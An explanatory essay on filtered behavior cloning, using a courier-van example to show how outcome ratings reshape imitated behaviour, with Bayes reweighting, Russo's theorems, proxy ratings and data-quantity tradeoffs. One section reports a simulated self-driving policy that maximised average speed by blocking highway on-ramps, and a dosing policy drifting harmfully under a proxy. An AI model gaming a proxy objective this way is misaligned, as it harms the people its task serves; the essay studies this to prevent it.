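# Choosing Which Humans to Imitate When Demonstrations Are Filtered by Outcome Ratings

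## Copying only the behaviour that turned out well

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by training it to predict what a person did in recorded examples of that task. Filtered behavior cloning works the same way, except that someone first scores how each recording turned out and keeps only the recordings that pass a test. Language-model developers do this when they sample many answers, keep the highly rated ones and train on those. Robotics groups do it with recordings of robot arms. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists these and other uses, which go by different names but all imitate the actions that preceded success.

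Filtering demonstrations by outcome ratings, which builders tend to think of as a cleaning step, also helps to set the machine's goal. Behaviour that tends to get high ratings becomes more common in the data and then in what the machine does.

### A courier's recorded trips

Suppose a courier delivers a van full of parcels each day, and the van's computer logs the trip. At every moment it records the situation (where the van is, which parcels remain, the time, the traffic) and what the driver does next (which stop to make, which street to take, where to park). This log is a demonstration, a recording of someone doing the task that serves as training data. One complete trip, from loading to the last parcel, is an episode. Afterwards, the episode gets an outcome rating, a score for how it turned out, perhaps the average star rating from customers.

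Now suppose the company wants a driverless van to do the same job. Its engineers need a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes how to clone one. The engineers collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the recorded actions, and adjust the policy until the gap is small. If the driver went from the bakery to the school, training raises the probability of "school" in situations like that one. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to write down what makes a route good. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which a person can show much more easily than specify.

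*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers drove in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Amazon released them for a competition, giving the order of stops and a quality label of high, medium or low for each route. In the winning entry, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) computed the quickest possible tour through the stops of each of 1,107 high-rated routes. The drivers' tours took 12.9% longer on average. Cook and colleagues infer that the drivers were probably respecting constraints that travel time leaves out, which a planner that only minimised time would miss. But some of the extra time may just as well come from habit or inefficiency, which a clone would copy too.

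### Why plain copying gives average results

The logs come from many drivers, on good days and bad ones. The behavior policy is the mixture of habits that produced the data before any filtering, and a perfect clone reproduces that mixture. If three drivers in ten block the cycle lane outside a certain shop, the driverless van blocks it about three times in ten. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved under simplified conditions that a perfect imitation of a group never outscores the group's best member.

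A policy can get around this limit by always taking its most probable action instead of varying its actions as the demonstrators did. This works like a majority vote among them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always played its most probable move. But a majority vote removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If seven in ten drivers roll through a stop sign, the van will roll through it every time.

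Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested both kinds of error on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object to a goal, with defects in 40% of the demonstrations. When the defects were minor (shaky movements, recordings cut short), the policy cloned from this mixed data succeeded 55% of the time, against 72% for a policy trained only on clean data. When the demonstrator dropped the object partway, the figures were 36% and 63%. Bedi attributes the larger loss from drops to how errors average over many demonstrations, since wobble in random directions tends to cancel out but a specific wrong action at a specific moment never does. The 17 points lost to minor defects suggest that the cancelling is far from complete, though the exact sizes are uncertain because the results come from three training runs.

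Cloned policies also copy the demonstrator's speed. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies to place a nut on a rod in simulation, using recordings from two experienced and two inexperienced operators. The inexperienced pair took 1.74 times as long as the experienced pair to get from grasp to finish, and policies cloned from the inexperienced pair took 1.95 times as long as those cloned from the experienced pair. A dataset drawn half from each pair needed 13% more demonstrations than the value of each pair's data on its own would predict.

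A clone's small mistakes also accumulate. One odd turn takes the van to a street that few drivers used, where it has little data to learn from and is more likely to make another mistake. Gammelli and colleagues treat this as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Filtering can change the mixture of recordings so that the van copies the better trips, but it does not solve this problem. It may even leave more streets without data, because it removes recordings.

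### Three ways to use a rating

The simplest method is to delete the low-rated episodes and clone the rest. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) did this with the courier data in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. They dropped the 102 routes with a low label and trained a model on the other 6,010 to predict which delivery zone a driver would visit next.

A less drastic method is to keep every episode and give the better ones more weight. Wu and colleagues note that the winning team gave high-rated routes more weight than medium ones when it drew its rules from them. Weighting can be simple. *Large Reward Models* (2026), which describes robots that learn from their own scored attempts, just adds extra copies of the better recordings to the dataset.

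Another method is to give the model the rating as an input. During training, the policy receives each situation together with the score that the episode went on to earn, and in use the operator enters a high score. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) base *Reward-Conditioned Policies* on the observation that a mediocre trip is a correct example of how to get a mediocre result, so every recording can be used for training. When the score is the return, which is the total numerical reward collected in an episode, the policy is called return-conditioned.

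None of these methods, in its basic form, estimates how good an action is. Offline reinforcement learning, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as learning a reward-seeking policy from a fixed dataset without trying actions out, usually does so by estimating the total reward that tends to follow an action in a given situation. Suppose a driver ordered the morning's stops very well and then lost two hours to a flat tyre. Deletion discards the whole day, weighting reduces the influence of all of it, and a return-conditioned policy learns the morning's choices as part of a poor result. A method that values actions one at a time can still rate the morning's choices highly.

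Estimating how well actions will turn out introduces a new kind of error. If no driver ever cut through the pedestrian precinct, nothing in the data contradicts an inflated estimate of how well that would go, and a policy built to pick the action with the highest estimate may pick it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of this and recommends plain cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. The two families also overlap more than their names suggest. Gammelli and colleagues describe a form of cloning that weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action in the same situation, and calculating the advantage requires a value estimate.

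*D&A* (2026), a paper on using AI models to score robot videos, says that plain and filtered cloning are both strictly limited by the average performance of their training data, while reinforcement learning can beat the demonstrator. This seems too strong. For a filtered clone, the relevant average is that of the recordings the filter kept, and the purpose of filtering is to raise that average. The chess network also beat every player it learned from.

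### Where the score comes from

A return is calculated from a formula that somebody wrote, such as one point for every parcel delivered on time minus a tenth of a point per kilometre. It is exact and repeatable, but it ignores anything the formula omits. A measured outcome records how an episode ended, such as whether the van crashed or the patient survived. Few people would dispute it, but it is a single fact about a long episode and may owe a lot to luck. A person's judgement, such as the customer's star rating or Tesla's five-star standard for human driving, can reflect courtesy, smoothness and other things that nobody thought to measure. It can also reflect things unrelated to the delivery, such as the customer's disappointment with what was in the parcel. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) points out that human definitions of data quality do not always fit what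 a robot can do, so people may judge well by human standards and still choose badly for a machine.

AI models now do some of this judging. Lee (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to score videos of robots. In experiments on a real robot, learning from these scores worked better than learning from an existing Google model's scores, but not as well as learning from human scores.

In practice, a rating can combine several sources. According to Merchán and colleagues, Amazon's labels drew on delivery defects, route attributes, driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Cook and colleagues say only that Amazon classified the routes "for undisclosed reasons". So a contestant who deleted the low-rated routes was selecting for something they could not inspect.

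### Wrong ratings and blind ratings

A filter's proxy objective is the measurable goal it actually favours. This can differ from the goal its designers intend, either because the rating is wrong or because it doesn't measure something they care about.

A wrong rating rewards something the designers do not want. If the company requires an identity check for parcels of medicine, but customers give more stars to drivers who skip it, the filter is more likely to keep trips without the check. A blind rating omits something that matters. For example, no customer knows that the van stood in a cycle lane three streets away, so the stars carry no direct information about it.

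Personnel psychologists made much the same distinction long ago. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from an American society of work psychologists, uses two terms from a 1950 article by Brogden and Taylor. Criterion contamination occurs when a measure of performance includes irrelevant things, and criterion deficiency occurs when it leaves out relevant ones. One measure can have both problems. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the example of job-training grades, which may depend too much on verbal ability and may also leave out the handling of equipment. A rating can also include the right considerations in the wrong proportions, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls misweighting.

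Bedi's experiment shows both failures on the same defect, the dropped object. One automatic quality score, based on statistical outliers in the arm's commands, ranked good demonstrations above defective ones only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Filtering by it barely changed the policy's success rate (35%, against 36% with no filter). Another score, which favoured smooth movement, ranked the defective demonstration higher in about three-quarters of comparisons, and the policy filtered by it succeeded 27% of the time. With only three training runs, the drop to 27% could be chance, though a drop is what one would expect.

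Blind ratings do harm when the behaviour customers can't see helps produce the outcome they rate. Suppose drivers blocked a cycle lane on 300 of 1,000 trips, and the company keeps the 500 best-rated trips. If blocking the lane is unrelated to the ratings, about 150 of those 300 trips are kept, and the share stays at 30%. But blocking the lane saves time, and customers like early parcels. If 200 of the 300 trips land in the better-rated half, the share rises to 40%, even though no customer knew the lane was blocked.

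In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective of this sort without limit makes the overall result arbitrarily bad. A single round of filtering is far milder, since it only changes the proportions of things people already did. Repeated rounds, or a very strict cutoff, are closer to pursuing the objective without limit.

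Correcting wrong ratings requires a different scoring rule or different raters. If the raters couldn't see what mattered, the fix is new information, such as camera footage or a parking record. Collecting ten times as many star ratings from the same customers would solve neither problem.

### The curator's decisions

Whoever prepares the data has six decisions to make, roughly in this order.

1. The success criterion is the test an episode must pass to stay in. It could be four stars, no complaints, or every parcel on time, and the choice can change who looks good. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a dataset from the inexperienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large to match one from the experienced pair when the robot had 25 seconds to finish. With 100 seconds it had to be only 1.11 times as large.
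2. Then comes the amount to keep. Deleting Amazon's low-rated routes costs under 2% of the data, while keeping only the high-rated ones costs more than half.
3. Some trips go well because the roads were empty. The curator has to decide how many trips to look at before treating a driver's pass rate, the share of that driver's trips that meet the criterion, as a sign of skill.
4. Somebody has to do the rating, and customers, dispatchers, other drivers and AI models will not agree.
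5. The unit of selection can be a driver, a trip or a moment. Choosing whole drivers brings in their bad days, and choosing moments requires someone to say which moment made the difference.
6. Last is the audit. Two of Bedi's quality scores were both fairly good at spotting the demonstrations with the dropped object, yet the policies trained on their selections succeeded 48% and 37% of the time. Bedi's advice is to judge a filter by the policy that comes out of it.

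## Deciding what counts as a good outcome

A courier's trip could reasonably count as a success if the customer gave five stars, or if the driver delivered everything and broke no traffic rule, but these two criteria can shift the driverless van's behavior in opposite directions. Probability theory gives the exact size of each shift, using only how often drivers took each action and how often each action led to a pass.

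### How filtering changes the odds of an action

In the cycle-lane example, the pass rate was two-thirds for trips with a blocked lane (200 of 300) and one half for all trips. Multiplying the share of lane-blocking before filtering, 0.3, by two-thirds and dividing by one half gives the share after filtering, 0.4.

The same calculation works for any action in any situation. It is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, and the information here is that the episode passed. Write π₀(a | s) for the probability that the behavior policy takes action a in situation s. Write Q(s, a) for the pass rate of the episodes in which it does so, and V(s) for the pass rate of all episodes that reach s. Of the episodes that reach s, a fraction π₀ × Q contain action a and go on to pass, and a fraction V pass whatever the driver did there. Dividing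 one by the other gives the probability of the action among the passing episodes:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

A clone that fits the kept recordings perfectly follows π₊. An action becomes more common if its pass rate is above average for the situation, and less common if it is below. An action that no driver took still has probability zero. Since no pass rate can exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V, so a filter that passes half the episodes can at most double it.

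*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same reweighting for policies that take a desired outcome as an input. Biologists also use this reweighting in a standard equation for natural selection, given in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), where a type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. When demonstrations are filtered by outcome, the success criterion defines their fitness.

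### What the right criterion achieves

Suppose couriers drive in three styles (cautious, normal and hurried), each on a third of trips. A trip truly succeeds if the driver delivers every parcel and breaks no traffic rule. Cautious trips succeed 90% of the time, normal ones 80% and hurried ones 40%, so 70% of all trips succeed.

If the company could check this for every trip and kept only the true successes, the share of cautious driving would rise from 0.333 to 0.333 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.429. Normal driving would rise to 0.381 and hurried driving would fall to 0.190. A clone that drove in these proportions would succeed 76.7% of the time.

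Russo proved that the relative size of such gains equals a quantity called action-influence. To calculate it, divide the standard deviation of the success rates across actions by their mean, and square the result, weighting each action by how often the behavior policy takes it. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.216 and the mean is 0.70, so the action-influence is (0.216 / 0.70)², or 0.095. The relative improvement is the gain of 0.067 divided by 0.70, which is also 0.095.

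Russo measures the size of the change in behaviour by the chi-squared divergence. To compute it, one divides each action's new probability by its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over actions using the old probabilities. The three ratios here are 1.286, 1.143 and 0.571, so the divergence is again 0.095. Russo proves that relative improvement, size of policy change and action-influence are equal in every situation, for any task and any behaviour policy. An engineer can compute the size of the change from the two policies alone, so it could serve as a check on a filter.

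In a task with many decisions, "improvement" in this equality means the gain from making one decision under the new policy and all later ones under the old policy. The gain from following the new policy throughout is at least as large. Filtering moves probability towards actions with above-average success rates, so making the next decision under the new policy cannot lower the chance of success, even if the driver then returns to old habits. This is true in every situation the van might reach, so it also holds for each later decision until the trip ends. Exact filtering on the true criterion therefore cannot lower the success rate.

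Russo also identified the optimisation problem that filtering solves. A trust-region method in reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a set distance of the current policy. The distance is limited because estimates from old data become less reliable as behaviour changes. Normally an engineer chooses the distance measure and the limit. Filtered cloning is the exact solution to a problem of this kind, with situations weighted in proportion to how often successful episodes visit them. The distance is chi-squared divergence, and the limit is the total action-influence, which the data determine, so nobody has to tune it.

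So filtered cloning is a form of reinforcement learning, even though it never estimates the value of an action. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) had already shown that cloning curated data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse, and that reweighting the examples can tighten the bound. Russo's result is stronger in one respect, because it describes exactly where filtering ends up, whereas the bound may be loose.

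Chi-squared divergence is a cautious limit. It heavily penalizes raising the probability of actions that were rare in the data, but allows dropping actions altogether. Many other methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly. If drivers chose an action once in 10,000 times, a chi-squared limit of 0.1 lets its probability rise to about 0.3%, while a KL limit of 0.1, in the form closest to Russo's, lets it rise to about 2.3%.

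### Why the gain can be tiny

The same caution can make filtering improve the policy very little. In Russo's example, the choice is between two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behavior policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After filtering, the new policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so filtering has closed 1% of the gap. The action-influence, which equals the relative gain, is 0.0001.

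Safety criteria often make weak filters, even when they describe exactly the outcome a company wants, because serious failures are rare. Suppose half the trips in a driving dataset are careful and end without a crash 99.99% of the time, and the other half are careless and end without a crash 99.9% of the time. The careless trips are ten times as likely to end in a crash, but nearly all of them pass a filter that deletes every trip with a crash. The filter reduces their share of the data only from 50% to 49.98%.

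Repeating the process improves the success rate, but slowly. Russo had left open what happens if the company keeps training each new clone on filtered recordings of the previous one. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that under mild conditions the success rate converges to the best possible using only actions in the original data. In the slot-machine example, each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02, so the policy needs 230 rounds to pull that arm 99% of the time. For long tasks, their upper bound on the number of rounds can be enormous, though typical cases may be faster. Brun and Sun also point out that standard methods converge much more quickly when the success rates are known, but that slow change keeps learning stable.

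Another option is to learn from the failures that a filter discards. In the crash example, 91% of the crashes come from careless trips, so the discarded recordings contain most of the information about which style is dangerous. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) studied a method that imitates successes and also pushes the probability of actions in successful episodes above that of actions in failed ones. For tasks with a single decision, they proved this does at least as well as filtering, provided the push and the weight on imitation are large enough.

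The advantage is not guaranteed. When the push is weak, one version of the method can do worse than the behavior it started from. Another version, which measures each probability relative to the behavior policy, never does worse than that policy but can do worse than filtering. Sarangi and Sinha also constructed a task with several decisions in which plain filtering beats both versions at every setting. A stronger method raises whatever the criterion measures, so choosing the right criterion matters even more.

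### When the criterion is a proxy

The company probably cannot check every trip for traffic violations, but it has customers' star ratings. Customers like early parcels, so suppose cautious trips get five stars 50% of the time, normal trips 70% and hurried trips 90%. The average five-star rate is 70%, the same as the average rate of true success.

Keeping only five-star trips reduces the share of cautious driving to 0.238, leaves normal driving at 0.333 and raises hurried driving to 0.429. The clone's five-star rate rises to 73.8%, but its true success rate falls from 70% to 65.2%. The theorem guarantees improvement only on the criterion the company used to filter trips, which was the star rating.

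Russo derived a formula for the true improvement from filtering on a proxy criterion, divided by the improvement from filtering on the true criterion. An action's advantage here is its success rate minus the average for the situation. The formula multiplies the correlation between the proxy and true advantages by the square root of the ratio of the proxy action-influence to the true action-influence.

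| Style | True success rate | True advantage | Five-star rate | Star advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Normal | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | +0.2 |

The action-influence is 0.054 for stars and 0.095 for true success, and the square root of their ratio is 0.756. Multiplying this by the correlation between the two columns of advantages, −0.945, gives −0.714. Filtering on stars should therefore lower the success rate by 71.4% of the amount that faithful filtering would raise it. Faithful filtering raises it by 0.067, so filtering on stars should lower it by 0.048, from 0.70 to 0.652, which matches the direct calculation.

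The formula also implies that a proxy can work better than the true criterion. In the example of the two slot-machine arms, if a green light followed the worse arm 10% of the time and the better arm 90% of the time, filtering on the light would raise the success rate to 0.504, a gain 80 times as large as that from filtering on success itself. If the light favoured the worse arm by the same margin, the success rate would drop to 0.496. A sharp proxy is therefore most tempting when the true criterion barely separates the actions, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the sign of its correlation with success. Russo uses the same formula to explain why demanding high returns can help up to a point and then hurt.

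The correlation also has to hold in each situation. Hurrying may be harmless on an empty ring road and dangerous outside a school, while customers reward it equally in both places. If the proxy and true advantages have a positive or zero correlation in every situation, one exact round of filtering cannot lower true success, but a positive correlation across all trips does not guarantee this.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied learners that optimise a proxy much harder than one round of filtering does. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal under some existing pattern of behaviour. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The true goal was to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximise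 average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The true score fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380.

Laidlaw and colleagues then proved that limiting a policy's chi-squared divergence from existing behaviour can control the damage. The guaranteed improvement in true performance grows with the proxy gain and shrinks as the policy moves away from existing behaviour. It shrinks faster when the proxy is only weakly correlated with true performance. When they added a penalty of this kind in the traffic simulation, the true score reached −1,150, better than ordinary driving.

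Filtering has a built-in chi-squared limit on how much the choice of action changes in each situation, whereas the limit in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem also covers which situations the policy ends up in. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, and policies that stayed close to the original choice of dose tended to give slightly less each time. These small reductions added up until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. None of the penalties on the choice of action alone improved on the original treatment, while penalties on the situations reached did. Small changes could add up in the same way over a long delivery route.

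The harm from a bad proxy also accumulates when the filter is repeated. If the company filtered on star ratings for ten rounds, collecting new trips from each new clone, 92% of driving would be hurried and true success would fall to 43%. Ten rounds of filtering on the true criterion would raise true success to 88%.

### Goals that the rating leaves out

Filtering can also change things the criterion doesn't measure, and the Bayes formula gives the size of the change. For any quantity that depends on the action, filtering changes the average by the covariance between that quantity and the pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate. Covariance is positive when two things tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Russo uses this relation to prove the proxy formula, where the quantity is true success, but it also holds for noise, fuel use or the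 number of cyclists frightened.

Suppose cautious trips use 10 litres of fuel, normal trips 11 and hurried trips 15, for an average of 12. Fuel use doesn't count towards either the star rating or the test of true success. Filtering on stars still raises the average to 12.5 litres, because hurried driving earns more stars, while filtering on true success lowers it to 11.3. The average would stay at 12 only if fuel use were uncorrelated with the pass rate. If customers later cared less about early parcels, the star filter could start saving fuel without anyone deciding that it should.

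Inspecting the kept trips may not reveal the problem. With 300 trips, 100 in each style, the filter keeps 50 cautious, 70 normal and 90 hurried trips, or 210 in all. All the kept cautious and normal trips could be true successes, along with 40 of the hurried ones. In that case, 160 of the 210 kept trips, or 76%, truly succeeded, which looks better than the original 70%. The clone trained on them would still succeed only 65% of the time. The 50 kept cautious trips all went well, for instance, but the clone can only copy the cautious style, which fails one time in ten. Russo makes the general point that successful recordings reflect good luck as well as good choices, and that imitation reproduces only the choices.

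The direct remedy is to add the neglected goal to the criterion, if the company can observe it. The table compares the options for the three styles. In the last row, stars and true success are assumed to be independent within each style.

| Trips kept | Cautious / normal / hurried | True success | Five-star rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% / 33% / 33% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| True successes | 43% / 38% / 19% | 76.7% | 65.2% |
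| Five-star trips | 24% / 33% / 43% | 65.2% | 73.8% |
| Five-star true successes | 33% / 41% / 26% | 72.8% | 68.7% |

Requiring trips to pass both tests raises true success, but by less than half as much as faithful filtering does, and the five-star rate falls slightly below where it started. It also leaves only 46% of the trips to learn from, compared with 70% for either test alone. Each added condition reduces the data, and the resulting balance between goals depends on the pass rates, so it may not be the one the company would have chosen.

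### Graded scores and mixed purposes

Many ratings are scores on a scale, but Russo's theorems require a pass or a fail. Scores can be converted without changing the original goal by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and keeping each episode with a probability equal to its score. An episode that scores 0.7, for example, has a 70% chance of being kept. A policy's pass rate then equals its average score, so the guarantee applies to that average. Cloning every episode with a weight equal to its score has the same effect on average, without the random draw.

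The conversion also requires choosing which rating counts as zero. Suppose one route averages four stars and another averages five. If stars are divided by five, the pass rates are 0.8 and 1.0, and filtering increases the better route's share relative to the other by 25%. If one star counts as zero and five as one, the pass rates are 0.75 and 1.0, and the increase is 33%. Both scales rank all policies in the same order, but the filter favors the better route more strongly on the second because the one-star gap is larger relative to the average when measured from the new zero.

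Pooling recordings made for different purposes causes more serious trouble. Eysenbach and colleagues analysed methods that label each recording with an outcome it happened to achieve, whatever the demonstrator was attempting, and then train a policy to produce any outcome on request. These methods in effect average everyone's behaviour and then reweight it. Reweighting can only help, but it may not make up for the harm done by averaging. In their example, with two equally common tasks, the final policies earned about 13% less reward than those that produced the data. They also proved that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse with each repetition.

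Suppose dispatchers ask half the couriers for speed and the other half for a smooth ride. The main road gives a fast trip 80% of the time and the back road 60%. Couriers asked for speed take the main road nine times in ten, and 78% of their trips are fast. The others take it one time in ten. In the pooled data, each road accounts for half the trips, and 70% of trips are fast. A clone trained only on the fast trips would be fast 71.4% of the time, while a clone of the couriers asked for speed would be fast 78% of the time. The theorem guarantees an improvement only over the pooled behavior policy, which includes the couriers who were asked for a smooth ride.

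### What the guarantee assumes

Russo's main results describe a clone that fits its target exactly, which requires ample data and a flexible enough model. A real clone makes errors, and Russo bounds how much they can change the success rate. In tasks where each action has a predictable effect, such as adding words to a text, a clone with an excess prediction loss of 0.02 per episode (in natural-log units) can differ from an exact clone's success rate by at most 0.10. That is more than the 0.067 gained by faithful filtering in the three-styles example, so a clone could fit quite closely and still do worse than the original drivers. The bound is looser on real roads, where chance also affects which situations the van reaches.

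The analysis also assumes a single, fixed behavior policy whose choices depend only on the recorded situation. Data from several drivers can violate this assumption. Suppose one driver loads the van from front to back and takes parcels from the front, while another loads it in reverse and takes parcels from the back. Both deliver the right parcel every time, so every trip passes the filter. But if the log does not record how the van was loaded, the clone mixes the two ways of picking parcels and often takes the wrong one. Russo notes that in such cases the policy's input may have to include the history of the episode, which here means the loading as well as the route.

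## Deciding how much of the data to keep

Russo's guarantee assumes that the clone has ample data, and every filter reduces the amount. Out of 10,000 logged courier trips, the best half is 5,000, the best tenth is 1,000 and the best hundredth is 100. Each stricter cut raises the average quality of the driving, but a clone trained on 100 trips will soon reach streets that none of those trips covered.

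Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put both sides of this trade into one formula. For tasks where an episode earns at most 1 point in total, they proved that a clone's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most about

(C − 1) × H / 2 + S × H / N

H is roughly the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of distinct situations, and N is the number of recorded steps. C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a situation to how often that action occurs there in the data. If the data come from the best policy itself, C = 1. Logarithmic factors are left out.

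Deleting poor episodes can lower C, which shrinks the first term, but it also lowers N, which raises the second. With 1,000 situations, 50 steps per episode and a million recorded steps, the second term is 0.05 for the full data, 0.1 for half of it, 0.5 for a tenth and 5 for a hundredth. No policy can fall short by more than 1 point, so the formula gives no useful guarantee when only a hundredth of the data is kept. The formula describes the worst case, and real networks do better because they generalise between similar situations.

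### Results at different cuts

Top-percentage cloning ranks the episodes by return, keeps the best few percent and clones those. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reported an early test of it in *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*. They used recordings of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, that covered a learning agent's whole training, from its first attempts to competent walking. They cloned the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of episodes, and all four clones were mediocre. They published the four returns only as curves, but they also reported that cloning everything gave a return of 2,100, averaged over five runs, compared with 2,685 for the average recording and 4,866 for the fully trained agent. They call this problem the quantity-quality dilemma.

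One solution was to clone in stages. On a simulated hopping robot, an untrained network scored about 370 after cloning four expert recordings and about 2,800 after cloning 256. A partly trained network that started at about 1,360 reached 2,900 from a single recording, though results varied a lot between runs. So at each stage the method picks recordings close to what the current policy would do, clones them, and then discards recordings with low returns. It reached 4,391 on Walker2d. Deleting the worst fifth of the data after each stage instead was less stable.

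In the same year, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) reported much better results from strict cuts. The paper introduced a return-conditioned policy and compared it with top-percentage cloning. In the table, a score of 100 matches an expert policy for the robots and a professional player for the games.

| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot datasets, average | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
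| Hopper, recordings from throughout training | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, recordings from one mediocre policy | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Breakout (Atari game) | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong (Atari game) | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Keeping only the highest-rated recordings helped most when the recordings ranged from bad to good. It made no difference when one policy had produced all the data, and it made the policies cloned from Atari data perform much worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the Atari results to scarce data, though each Atari set held 500,000 steps, more than some of the robot sets. The amount of data needed probably depends on how varied the situations are, and a game screen can vary in far more ways than a robot's joint angles.

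Keeping only a small fraction of the data can work if the pool is large and the rest is nearly worthless. In another of their tests, an agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door, and the data came from randomly moving agents that succeeded about 3% of the time. Cloning only the successes produced an agent that succeeded 70% of the time with a pool of 1,000 recordings (about 30 of which would have been successes) and 95% of the time with 10,000. Cloning every recording produced one that succeeded less than 2% of the time.

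Chen and colleagues regard top-percentage cloning as a diagnostic rather than a realistic method, because the only way to find the best percentage is to try out the resulting policies. The courier company would have to test-drive a separate clone for each percentage it considered.

Strict filtering seems to help less with human demonstrations. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, a comparison from Meta, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found that policies cloned from simulated-robot data did best when trained on the top 20 to 40% of it. They also cloned human operators of varying skill who steered a robot arm. Policies trained on the better operators alone succeeded 80.2% of the time. Adding the middling operators gave 82.2%, and adding the worst ones as well gave 79.6%, differences within the spread between runs. The worst operators'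 recordings therefore did almost no harm in the mixture, even though policies trained on them alone succeeded only 59.5% of the time.

In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, a 2022 study on a physical robot, cloning all the recordings of a pick-and-place task also scored highest, at 0.818. The top 90% and the top 70% both scored 0.789, and the top half scored 0.723. On three easier tasks, the top 90% did slightly worse than the full data. Each gap is small compared with the variation between trials, but all six comparisons favoured keeping the full data.

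Newer results from other kinds of training also favour mild cuts. *RL-IF* (2026) discards the least useful data while an agent is still learning by trial and error. Discarding 10 to 20% worked best, and on one of its two simulated robots, discarding half was worse than discarding nothing. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) tested two language models on mathematics. The larger model did worse on all three tests when trained only on correct answers than when trained on unfiltered data, for example scoring 57.5% against 70.0% on one set of competition problems. The smaller model did about equally well either way. The paper also found that filters fixed at the start eventually stop helping, because they reflect what the model could do before training.

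### Filtering compared with offline reinforcement learning

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) makes the best recent case for filtering. It used nine simulated-robot datasets in which the whole score arrived at the end of the episode. Cloning the top 10% of episodes averaged 78.2, the Decision Transformer 75.4, and plain cloning 38.7. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used offline reinforcement learning method designed to avoid overestimating the value of untried actions, averaged 40.8. In two robot-arm tasks, fewer than a fifth of the recordings were successes. Cloning only those raised the success rate from 46% to 94% on one task and from 45% to 84% on the other.

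The timing of the score explains much of CQL's poor results. When Bhargava and colleagues ran it on the same nine datasets with points awarded along the way, it averaged 83.6, better than the filtered clones. CQL has to assign credit to earlier steps, which is harder when all the points arrive at the end. Top-percentage cloning uses only the total, so timing doesn't affect it. A courier's star rating also arrives at the end, which favours filtering.

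But filtering cannot combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose a delivery route has ten stretches, and drivers handle each one well half the time, independently. Among 1,000 trips, about one will be good throughout. Keeping trips with at least eight good stretches leaves about 55, and a policy trained to imitate those trips handles 82% of stretches well. The full log contains about 500 good examples of every stretch, so a method that could tell which stretches went well could learn to drive all ten well.

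Kumar and colleagues make this argument for navigation, where a failed trip may contain a segment of a successful one. They also prove that if the data include enough of what the best policy would do, the error bound for conservative offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the number of steps. The bound for cloning, filtered or not, grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. If a task becomes four times as long, the reinforcement learning bound doubles and the cloning bound quadruples.

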